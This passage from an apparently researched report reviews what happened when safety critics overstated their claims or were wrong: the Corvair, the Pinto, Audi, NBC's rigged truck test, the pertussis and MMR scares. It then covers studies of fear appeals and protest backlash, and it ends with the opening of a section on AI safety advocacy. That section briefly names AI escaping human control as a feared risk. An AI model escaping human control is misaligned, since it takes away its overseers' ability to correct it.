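The hepatitis B vaccine was more controversial than Kahan's contrast implies. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Critics Question Safety of Hepatitis B Vaccine* (1999) reported considerable controversy over giving the shots to infants, and a House subcommittee held a hearing in May 1999 on whether the vaccine was "helping or hurting public health". The conservative group Eagle Forum (1999) campaigned against the vaccine requirements, though by its count 42 states already had them. This partly supports Kahan, because opponents who arrived after the rules were in place achieved little for many years.

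The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines also differed in ways unrelated to Merck's lobbying. Federal officials recommended hepatitis B shots for babies in 1991 and not until 1995 for adolescents, so many parents never had to think about sex when they agreed to the shot. The HPV vaccine was new, cost $360 and was for girls of 11 and 12. Colgrove and colleagues list the vaccine's newness, the way the virus spreads and antivaccine activism as obstacles alongside Merck's involvement. Sonfield (2007) noted in *Merck Backs Off Campaign to Make Cervical Cancer Vaccination School Entry Requirement* that some mainstream health groups also thought the push for a requirement was too fast.

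Kahan contrasts the 90 percent of children who had the hepatitis B vaccine with the 33 percent of adolescent girls who had completed the HPV series, but school requirements raise vaccination rates, so the gap doesn't measure distrust alone. Rhode Island took the quieter route in 2015, when its health department required the HPV vaccine without a vote in the legislature. The rule survived protests from parents, but Rhode Island is a small Democratic state, and a health department in Texas might not have had the same success. Merck's campaign probably made the fight worse and more partisan, but the hepatitis B and HPV cases differ in too many ways to show that there would have been no fight without it.

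### Childhood vaccines since the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic turned vaccination in general into a party issue. Boston University's *Antivaccine Legislation Is Rising Rapidly in US States* examined 1,513 state vaccine bills from 2019 to 2023 and found that Republicans had sponsored 86 percent of the antivaccine bills, about a quarter of which became law. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, replaced the members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. That December the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every baby get the hepatitis B shot at birth, and the CDC adopted the change. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that more parents are refusing or delaying the shot. States still set school requirements, but almost 600 state and territorial laws and rules refer to the committee's advice, according to the Center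 for American Progress, a liberal think tank, so its votes can change state policy without any legislature acting.

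## What happens when safety critics overstate or are wrong?

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary long after researchers had refuted the best-known claim against vaccines, that the shot for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) causes autism. Critics of cars have also made charges that investigators later rejected or found overstated. Some of these critics lost their jobs or licenses. Others got a product changed or pulled from the market before anyone corrected them.

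### The Corvair

The first chapter of *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the 1960 to 1963 Corvair, which Nader called a "one-car accident". The engine sat at the back, and each rear wheel swung on a short axle that tilted the wheel in a hard turn. Nader argued that the tail could slide out without warning and the car could roll over. In 1970 he accused GM of hiding films of Corvairs rolling over at 26 to 30 miles per hour, and called on its chairman and president to resign.

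The government tested a Corvair in Texas in 1971 beside a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen and a Renault. Most cars run wide in a fast turn, but a Corvair near its limit turned more tightly than the driver intended. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) found that this change began only when the sideways force reached about 0.4 of the car's weight, while ordinary drivers seldom go beyond 0.3. The test cars had outriggers, side supports that touch the ground when a car is about to tip. The outriggers on the Volkswagen and the Renault touched in some tests, but those on the Corvair, Falcon and Valiant never did. NHTSA concluded that the Corvair was no more likely to roll over or go out of control than some other cars of its time. Three outside experts reviewed the work and, according to the Corvair Society of America's *Unsafe at Any Speed*,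 agreed that the car had no safety defect.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In accident records from Utah, adjusted for drivers' ages, rollovers made up 9.1 percent of Corvair accidents and 9.2 percent of those in other light American cars. But in a second set of records, the figures for rollovers without an earlier collision were 14.8 percent for the Corvair and 10.9 percent for the others. NHTSA called this difference slight, though the Corvair's figure was more than a third higher. Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* describes a larger problem. In 1960 the racing driver Jerry Titus had complained of the Corvair's sudden loss of grip and found that about 170 pounds of sandbags behind the driver cured it, because the weight changed the angle of the rear wheels. NHTSA tested the cars only when fully loaded, which may have removed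 the fault it was looking for. One of Nader's associates had asked for fully loaded tests in addition to tests with lighter loads.

Nader was probably right that an early Corvair with only a driver aboard could surprise someone who cornered hard, but the evidence did not support the charge that it was uniquely unstable. This conclusion came too late to help the car, which GM had stopped making in 1969 after sales collapsed. The Ford Mustang had also taken many of its buyers. Lamm, in *The Flaws that Undid the Corvair*, says Nader had already won over the public by the time the government reported.

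The finding didn't undo the 1966 law either, because the law had never depended on the Corvair. The main argument for the law, based on Cornell's research, was that cars should protect people in a crash. NHTSA still had no handling standard in 1972, so a report that the Corvair handled normally contradicted no rule. GM's use of detectives, which had helped toughen the bill, was just as embarrassing whether or not the car was safe.

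### The Ford Pinto

*Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) accused Ford of knowingly selling a small car whose fuel tank ruptured when another car hit it from behind. It said that "by conservative estimates" 500 people, and possibly 900, had burned to death in crashes they would otherwise have survived. It also described a Ford memo that weighed the cost of an $11 improvement against 180 burn deaths a year, valued at $200,000 each. The article argued that this kind of reasoning was why Ford had left the Pinto unchanged for so long.

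In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, the law professor Gary Schwartz (1991) checked both claims. When NHTSA investigated, it knew of 38 rear-end collisions in which a Pinto had leaked fuel or caught fire. Those collisions killed 27 people and left 24 survivors with burns. The agency could count only the cases it learned of, so the true number was probably higher. But it would have had to miss about 19 of every 20 deaths for the figure of 500 to be right.

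Ford wrote the memo for regulators about three years after the Pinto went on sale. It covered fuel leaks in rollovers for all the cars and light trucks that the industry sold in a year, about 12.5 million. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA, as the article acknowledged.

Schwartz also compared death rates. Federal figures for 1975 and 1976, discussed by the car website The Autopian, put the Pinto in the middle of the range for small cars, with roughly 300 deaths per million cars a year. The Volkswagen Beetle had a higher rate. But these figures cover every kind of crash, and fires cause a small share of deaths, so a car could catch fire too easily and still have an average death rate.

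The article was right about the tank. According to the company documents it cited, every test above 25 miles per hour had ruptured the tank of an unmodified Pinto, and a one-dollar plastic shield had prevented this in one test. In 1978 NHTSA found the car defective, and Ford recalled about 1.4 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats for repairs that included a plastic shield (*Pinto Recall Report*, 1978). In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) asked an official why the agency had singled out the Pinto when most small cars would have failed the same test. He answered that a shoplifter can't excuse himself by saying that his friends got away with it. Lee and Ermann argue that the design came out of the routine work of separate departments rather than from a single decision to market an unsafe car.

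Few people heard the corrections. The article won a National Magazine Award, and business ethics teachers kept using the memo as the standard example of corporate callousness. In February 1978 a California jury awarded $127.8 million over one Pinto fire, though the judge cut most of it. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980.

### Audi and "60 Minutes"

In March 1986 New York's attorney general held a press conference with the Center for Auto Safety, which Nader had founded, and a group of Audi owners. They said the Audi 5000 could leap forward from a standstill while the driver pressed the brake. That November the CBS program "60 Minutes" interviewed a mother whose Audi had killed her son. The program also showed an Audi's accelerator pedal going down by itself, but did not tell viewers that an expert witness had rigged the car by feeding compressed air into its transmission.

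Pollard and Sussman (1989), in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, studied ten car models for NHTSA, most of which had unusually high complaint rates. If a car surges at full power while its brakes fail, then works normally afterwards, two systems must have failed and recovered on their own. They found no plausible way for brakes to do this, and physical signs of brake failure in only a handful of the thousands of reported cases. They concluded that drivers had most probably pressed the accelerator by mistake. Drivers who are sure they are pressing the brake will press harder when the car speeds up, so the people who complained could have been sincere.

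The study put part of the blame on the cars. Some Audis had a fault in the idle control that could make the car lurch for up to two seconds, enough to startle a driver into hitting the wrong pedal. All the high-complaint models the researchers measured had pedals that were easy to confuse. Audi had already begun a recall in January 1987 to install a shift lock, which keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake, and complaint rates were lower for cars with the lock. About 95 percent of owners had the work done, against a normal rate of 60 to 65 percent, according to Reason's *Trapped Inside the Safety Belt*. Shift locks later became compulsory on new American cars with automatic transmissions. Unlike the seat-belt interlock, the shift lock required only what careful drivers already did, and drivers didn't revolt against it.

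The critics had thus prompted a good remedy despite naming the wrong cause, but Audi lost most of its American sales. They fell from 74,000 cars in the 1984 model year to 23,000 in 1989 and about 12,000 by the early 1990s, according to Jalopnik's *You Can Blame 60 Minutes For 'Unintended Acceleration'*. CBS did not retract the story and called the government's report "an opinion", according to The Truth About Cars' *The Audi 5000 Intended Unintended Acceleration Debacle* (2010). The Center for Auto Safety kept its influence in Congress and the press but damaged its standing with regulators. Fifty of NHTSA's defect investigators signed an open letter accusing it of undermining their work by whipping up hysteria. Reason, a libertarian magazine, is hostile to the center, but the letter came from the career engineers the center most needed to persuade.

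### NBC's truck fire

NBC faced worse consequences for a smaller deception. In November 1992 its program "Dateline" reported that GM pickup trucks built from 1973 to 1987 were prone to catching fire because their fuel tanks sat outside the frame, where a car could hit them from the side. The report ended with a test crash in which a truck burst into flames. NBC's contractors had fixed toy rocket engines under the truck to make sure that any spilled fuel would ignite, and the program didn't mention them.

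GM's investigators tracked the wrecked trucks to a junkyard and found the evidence. On February 8, 1993, the company sued NBC and showed reporters what it had found. The program's presenters apologized on the air the next evening. NBC paid GM about $2 million toward the cost of its investigation, and the president of NBC News resigned within weeks. GM had apologized in 1966 for sending detectives to investigate a critic's private life, but this time it investigated the critic's evidence.

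NBC's fake didn't show that the trucks were safe, and the accident records that worried NHTSA had never depended on it. A few days before GM sued, an Atlanta jury had awarded $105 million to the parents of a teenager who died in a burning GM pickup, although a higher court later overturned the verdict. In April 1993 NHTSA asked GM to recall the trucks, and GM refused. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, announced in October 1994 that a defect in them had led to about 150 deaths. Two months later the government dropped the matter in return for $51 million from GM for safety programs. NBC's stunt may have helped GM resist a recall.

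### The whooping cough and MMR scares

The false alarm about Audi did buyers little harm because they could switch to another car, but parents who skipped a vaccine exposed their own children and other people's to disease.

In January 1974 doctors at a London children's hospital described 36 children who had suffered convulsions or other brain disorders after the whooping cough vaccine, most of them within a day of an injection. Television programs showed disabled children, and parents campaigned for compensation. Some doctors took their side, including Gordon Stewart, a professor of public health in Glasgow. The vaccination rate among British children fell from about 80 percent to about 30 percent by the end of the decade.

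A list of such cases can't show that the vaccine was to blame. Babies got several injections in their first year, which is also when severe epilepsy often begins, so some would have had a first seizure soon after an injection by chance. A large British study estimated in 1981 that one injection in 310,000 might cause lasting brain damage. In 1988 a High Court judge reviewed the evidence at length and found it insufficient to show that the vaccine could cause such damage. Samuel Berkovic and colleagues (2006) tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on the vaccine and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Fever from the injection may have triggered the first seizure in these 11 patients, who already had the disease.

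Whooping cough returned to Britain in two large epidemics, the first with more than 100,000 reported cases between 1977 and 1979. *Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (Gangarosa et al., 1998) compared countries where campaigns against the vaccine had disrupted vaccination, including Britain, Japan and Sweden, with countries that had kept it up, such as Hungary, Poland and East Germany. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times more common in the first group. Countries count cases differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but that can't explain why the disease surged within Britain and Japan soon after vaccination fell. Japan recorded about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979. The critics had been right that the old vaccine often made babies feverish and miserable, and Japan then switched to a purified vaccine that caused fewer fevers. Most rich countries later adopted purified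 vaccines too.

The MMR scare began in February 1998 with a paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, most of them autism. The parents or doctors of eight children had linked the first symptoms to the vaccine. Wakefield and his colleagues acknowledged in the paper that they had not proved a connection, but at a press conference he recommended separate vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella. Uptake in England fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008.

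In 2002 a Danish study of more than half a million children found that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine. Two years later the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had not disclosed payments from lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers. Ten of the paper's twelve other authors withdrew its interpretation. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted the paper, and Britain's medical regulator struck Wakefield off for misconduct. Deer later showed that the paper had misreported the children's histories. Uptake in England climbed back above 90 percent, but in 2012 and 2013 measles broke out around Swansea in Wales, largely among teenagers who had missed the vaccine during the scare. Wakefield moved to the United States and kept a following there. In November 2025, with Kennedy in charge of the health department, the CDC changed its website to say that the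 evidence did not support the statement that vaccines do not cause autism.

### Warnings on antidepressants

An accurate warning may also do harm. In October 2004 the FDA ordered antidepressant makers to add a boxed warning, its strongest kind, about suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents. The agency had combined data from 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4 percent of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent of those on placebos, and no one in the trials died by suicide. Few people dispute these figures, but there is disagreement about what happened after the warning.

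After the warnings, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants to young people. Robert Gibbons and colleagues (2007) pointed out that youth suicide had risen 14 percent between 2003 and 2004 and suggested the warnings were responsible. But American prescriptions fell mostly after 2004, and youth suicide declined in 2005. Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) found in the records of large health plans that antidepressant use among adolescents was about 31 percent below its earlier trend in the second year after the warnings. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they treated as a sign of suicide attempts, were about 22 percent higher, while deaths by suicide did not change. Critics replied that such poisonings include accidents and leave out most suicide attempts.

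Stephen Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed the studies with the strongest designs, several of which Soumerai had co-written, and concluded that the FDA's antidepressant warnings had reduced treatment and increased suicide. Other researchers, including Glen Spielmans and colleagues (2020), defend the warning because it described a real risk and population trends can't show who died for lack of a drug. The fall in treatment is well established, but the effect on suicide is still uncertain, partly because youth suicide rose for a decade after 2007 for reasons nobody has fully explained. The FDA had advised doctors to watch young patients closely, but many seem to have stopped diagnosing or treating them instead. This suggests that a warning should also say what to do about the untreated illness.

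### When an error discredits a campaign

Safety critics sometimes succeed even when their claims are inaccurate. The Pinto recall followed a death estimate that was probably many times too high, and GM dropped the Corvair three years before the government published its findings on the car. Corrections tend to come late, in engineering reports and law reviews that few people read.

Faked evidence damages critics more than an honest mistake does, if someone proves the fakery. The London doctors of 1974 reported what they had seen, and their careers didn't suffer. NBC and Wakefield were caught hiding something, which gave the public a simple reason to stop listening. CBS had also shown a rigged car but suffered little for it, probably because it never admitted wrongdoing and Audi had nothing to show the public that was as easy to grasp as NBC's toy rocket.

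It matters even more whether the campaign has other evidence. The Corvair was one example in an argument about all cars, and the rest of the argument held up without it. The GM trucks had a record of real fires. Wakefield claimed that a vaccine given to almost every child caused autism, and when the Danish study contradicted this, there was no other evidence to support it. This convinced most doctors and, eventually, most British parents. It had much less effect on people who distrusted the researchers who refuted the claim. As in the HPV dispute, their distrust mattered more than the data.

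These cases are famous, so they may understate how much errors hurt critics. A campaign that collapsed early because its founders got something wrong would have left few records.

Mistaken warnings can also lead officials to dismiss later complaints that have better cause. Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA and then the advocacy group Public Citizen, told KPBS's *Runaway Cars* (2010) that after the 1989 study officials mostly dismissed reports of sudden acceleration as driver error. In August 2009 Mark Saylor, an off-duty California highway patrol officer, died with three relatives in a runaway Lexus whose accelerator had caught on a floor mat. NHTSA and NASA found no electronic fault in cars made by Toyota, which owns Lexus, but confirmed that mats and sticking pedals could hold the throttle open. In 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about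 both problems. Claybrook was defending fellow campaigners, and most of the earlier complaints probably were pedal errors. But the National Academies confirmed in a review that NHTSA was still using criteria from the 1989 study to sort complaints more than twenty years later.

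## What do experiments and surveys show about warnings, protest and backlash?

Experiments can show how people would have reacted to a different warning or a milder protest, which the history of a campaign can't. Researchers randomly assign people to read one version or another, then compare their answers. But these experiments usually measure only what people say a few minutes later.

### Do frightening warnings work?

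In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students one of three talks on tooth decay. The mildest worked best. A week later a net 36 percent of the students who heard it had moved closer to the advice, compared with 8 percent of those who had seen pictures of diseased gums. Janis and Feshbach thought fear had put the students on the defensive. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions they identified: people stopped paying attention, grew hostile to the speaker, or avoided the subject and played down the danger.

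Most later research found that fear does persuade. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people, to compare frightening messages with milder ones or none. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This effect is modest. A randomly chosen person who got the frightening message would score better than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

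The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people how to avoid the danger. It was larger for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits people had to keep up. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear backfired on average.

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, an experiment on alcohol warnings, describes the usual theory that people who hear of a threat try to control either the danger, by taking the advice, or their fear, by rejecting the message. They are more likely to take the advice if they believe it will protect them. This may help explain why antidepressant treatment fell after the FDA's boxed warning, which described the drugs' risks more fully than the risks of going without them.

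*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work, which Gerjo Kok and colleagues revived by arguing that they work only in very rare cases. Much of the dispute depends on what the studies measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear improved attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behavior, and in that study a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, which pooled experiments from 1990 to 2011, found that road-safety messages frightened people but hardly changed how they drove.

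Some messages can also backfire even if the average one doesn't. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of sick children to persuade them to vaccinate, and the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. On balance, frightening messages that include practical advice probably help a little, but tests of attitudes overstate their effect on behavior.

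### The anti-drug advertisements and reactance

Between 1998 and 2004 the US government spent nearly $1 billion on a campaign against teenage drug use, mostly television advertisements against marijuana. Robert Hornik and colleagues (2008) evaluated it by interviewing a national sample of young people aged 9 to 18 in four rounds, with 8,117 in the first. About 94 percent said they had seen the advertisements, typically two or three a week.

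Most of the comparisons showed no effect, and several of the others showed the opposite of what was intended. In one round, young people who had seen more advertisements were later less determined to avoid marijuana. Those who had seen more in the third round were also somewhat more likely to have started using it by the fourth. This link was weak (0.11 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), and the margin of error extended to zero. Because almost everyone had seen the advertisements, the researchers could only compare heavier viewers with lighter ones, who may have differed in other ways. They concluded that the campaign probably hadn't helped and might have caused delayed harm.

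They suggested that the constant advertisements may have taught teenagers that everyone else was using drugs, and may also have provoked reactance, the urge to resist a message or rule because it seems to threaten one's freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966, arguing that people want an option more once someone tries to take it away.

Rules can provoke reactance too. In the early 1970s, the county around Miami banned laundry detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. Michael Mazis and colleagues (1973) found that Miami shoppers then rated phosphate detergents more highly than did shoppers in Tampa, where they were still legal. Reactance is also a plausible reason so many drivers complained about the seat-belt interlock, which was much harder to ignore than a detergent ban.

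The "truth" advertisements against smoking avoided the problem by presenting the tobacco companies as the ones trying to control teenagers. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* compared them with "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign funded by the tobacco industry. Teenagers who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking, while those who remembered the industry's slogan had stronger intentions to smoke soon. The government redesigned its anti-drug campaign around independence and called it "Above the Influence". Michael Slater and colleagues (2011) found that 8 percent of students who knew these advertisements took up marijuana, compared with 12 percent of those who didn't.

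But health warnings can work on teenagers. The FDA's "The Real Cost" campaign stressed the harms of smoking. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimated that it kept about 348,000 Americans aged 11 to 18 from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. All of these evaluations compare people who saw or remembered more advertising with people who saw or remembered less, so they are weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The FDA also tested its messages on young people before broadcasting them, which may matter as much as the theme.

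### Extreme protest and support for the protesters

A blocked highway gets more news coverage than a march, but it also annoys more people. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Participants read about movements, such as animal rights or opposition to abortion, whose members either protested mildly or took more extreme action, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. Participants supported the movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less.

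Participants judged the extreme acts immoral, felt less connection with the protesters and so identified with them less. Sympathizers reacted the same way. Conservatives cooled toward anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals cooled toward anti-Trump protesters who held up traffic to a rally. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Activist's Dilemma* also reports a survey of 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they expected these to raise public support.

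The other half of the dilemma is that extreme protest wins attention and puts pressure on institutions. This claim rests on earlier research, and the six experiments did not test it.

### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

Most movements contain several groups. The anti-smoking movement, for example, included GASP and the American Cancer Society. A movement's radical wing can raise or lower support for its moderate wing, which is called the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this effect in two experiments with 2,772 people in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

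Everyone read about two groups in the same movement, and only the first group's description varied. In the first experiment, some people read that an animal rights group held marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on meat trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. Support for this group averaged 3.94 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it was radical. Support for the second, moderate group averaged 5.01 when the first was peaceful and 5.25 when it was radical, an increase about a quarter the size of the first group's loss.

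In the second experiment, on climate groups, support for the moderates also rose, from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. The moderates seemed less radical beside people who threw stones at oil workers' cars, so participants identified with them more. Support hardly changed when the other group instead made a radical demand, to end all use of fossil fuels within a year.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favored this result because participants read about one group right after the other. In real politics, opponents also try to persuade the public that the two groups are the same.

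Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) studied a real protest. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas projects, disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and supported it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose by two to three percentage points. James Ozden, one of the researchers, told Grist that it was "like a good-cop, bad-cop approach". But the study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events in those two weeks could have contributed. Ozden also founded Social Change Lab, which studies protest and is sympathetic to it.

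### Why the protest studies seem to disagree

Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, 8,001 French adults either read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure, or served as a control group. Reading about extreme protests lowered support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies, and the most extreme protest lowered it most. Extreme protests did not increase support for a moderate group.

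Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025, *Worth the Risk?*) gave 1,698 people in Germany a news report of a climate protest beside the transport ministry. Readers rated the protesters' action 8.0 on an 11-point scale when they stood in a park and 5.9 when they blocked the street next to it. Support for the protesters' demands and feelings toward other climate groups stayed the same. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain.

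| Study | Effect on the protesters | Effect on a moderate group | Effect on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | Lower support | Not the main question | Lower in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Lower support | Slightly higher support | No change |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Not the main question | Slightly higher support | Not the main question |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Lower support | No change | Lower support |
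| Joly and colleagues | Less approval of the action | No change | No change |
| Anthropocene Magazine, on Nylund and colleagues | Worse impressions | Not the main question | No change |

Much of the apparent conflict between these results arises because the experiments measured different things. People can dislike the protesters, think slightly better of their moderate allies and keep the same opinion of the cause. None of these experiments found that extreme tactics made the protesters more popular.

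The studies differ on whether protest reduces support for the cause. One reason may be that the German volunteers leaned left and already knew the blockades well. In the group that read about a protest in a park, 23 percent said the activists had blocked a street, so another story about a blockade may have told them little. The French sample was larger and representative, which makes the loss of support for climate policy harder to dismiss.

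Ozden raises another objection, summarized in a set of reading notes titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*. In an experiment everyone reads about the protest, whether it is mild or extreme, but in real life many more people hear about an extreme one. A blockade could therefore persuade a smaller share of the people who hear about it and still persuade more people in total. This holds only if the blockade gains more supporters than it loses. In the French experiment, extreme protest left people less supportive than the control group, and if that is typical, more coverage would reduce support further. Any benefit would then have to come from putting the subject on the agenda rather than from winning people over.

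Historical evidence suggests that protest can either win support or provoke backlash. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially those that police or white mobs attacked, drew news coverage of civil rights, and nearby counties voted 1.6 to 2.5 percent more Democratic. When protesters started the violence, coverage turned to crime and disorder, and Wasow estimates that white voters moved toward the Republicans.

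News coverage has worked against German climate activists too. Research by Hendrik Meyer and colleagues, described in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that the German press mostly presented Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, in terms of extremism and crime, while it covered the school strikers of Fridays for Future more in terms of their demands. Testori (2026) found in *Do Words Matter?* that framing and tactics are both associated with how people judge activists, and that these judgments are associated with whether people will support climate action that requires personal sacrifice.

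The same Hamburg article summarizes a 2025 review of radical flank studies by Chamberlain and Madsen. Many of the studies found that radicals helped moderates, but violent radicals were more likely to harm them. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrians, *They’re going too far* found that climate moderates gained support by openly distancing themselves from radicals. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics* reports that a protest at the Grand National, a British horse race, at first worsened attitudes toward animals, but that those attitudes had improved six months later.

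*Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of the evidence, finds that Social Change Lab's main conclusions are well supported but that the organization overstates the strength of some studies. That assessment seems fair for the radical flank effect, which is probably real in some settings but too small and unreliable for a campaign to plan around.

### Backlash without a change in public opinion

Before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in 2015, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and some commentators worried that moving too fast would turn the public against gay rights. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) tested this with online experiments and a real event. The researchers surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, a few weeks before the Court issued two rulings in favor of gay rights (UCI News, *Political science study co-authored by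 UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*). Comparing attitudes before and after the rulings, they found no turn against gay people in the general public. They found none among evangelical Christians either (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016, *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*).

Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) analyzed about a million responses to an online test of bias against gay people. Bias fell faster in states after they legalized same-sex marriage, but in states that had never legalized it themselves, bias rose after the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015. The respondents were volunteers and may not represent their states, but the result suggests that people may react worse to a rule that someone else imposes.

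Opponents of same-sex marriage did sometimes win, whether or not public opinion shifted. Iowa's supreme court legalized it in 2009, and the next year voters removed all three justices on the ballot, though same-sex marriage stayed legal there. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2021) argue in *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights* that leaders of anti-gay groups organized this opposition, rather than responding to a public that had changed its mind.

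A poll that asks only whether people support or oppose a rule can miss this kind of backlash. If 2 percent of Americans went from mildly disliking a rule to hating it, the share opposed wouldn't change. But a congressional district has about 760,000 people, so its representative would have about 15,000 furious constituents, many of whom might write or turn up at a hearing. Organized riders who hated motorcycle helmet laws got state legislators to repeal them, even though large majorities supported the laws.

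Bishin's findings don't contradict Patashnik's, because Patashnik counts organized resistance as backlash, while Bishin and colleagues look for a large, lasting change in opinion. Bishin's findings also may not fully apply to product safety. Same-sex marriage doesn't directly affect most people, but a ban on saccharin or a car that won't start gives ordinary people a personal reason to change their minds.

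### When the other party takes up the cause

Opinion on climate change shifted mostly among Republicans, who have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that messages from Democratic leaders helped cause this. People use signals from party leaders, called party cues, to work out which side of an issue is theirs, and Republicans can learn this from Democratic leaders as well as from their own.

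Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls to track climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to analyze news coverage from the same years. Skepticism moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. This correlation doesn't prove that the cues caused the skepticism, since politicians may also speak up when the public is already dividing. So they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online, which gave further evidence that the cues had an effect.

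*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution. American conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both, although scientists agree on both. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. Politicians argued constantly about climate change, while doubts about evolution seem to have had other sources.

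These studies show that the same warning can persuade fewer people once they associate it with the other party, an effect that a test of a single message will miss. They don't show that climate campaigners should have kept Democrats quiet. Al Gore and other Democrats also brought the subject to people who might otherwise have ignored it, and fossil-fuel companies paid to spread doubt about climate change regardless of what Democrats said.

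## What has AI safety advocacy achieved, and what opposition has it met?

AI safety advocates want governments and companies to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a disaster, for example by helping terrorists build weapons or by escaping human control. Many of them know how climate change divided Republicans and Democrats. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, said of that split, "We need to avoid this outcome at all costs." By December 2026, advocates had won disclosure laws in California and New York, and most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but Congress had passed no law regulating advanced AI.

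### From open letters to state laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no company stopped. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it, perhaps because it didn't call for any specific action.

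Advocates had more success working with officials. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety-test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has lasted longer. It requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, with fines possible from August 2026. Transformer credits safety advocates with some of the act's testing and transparency rules, but reports that European officials were preparing to weaken and delay parts of it.

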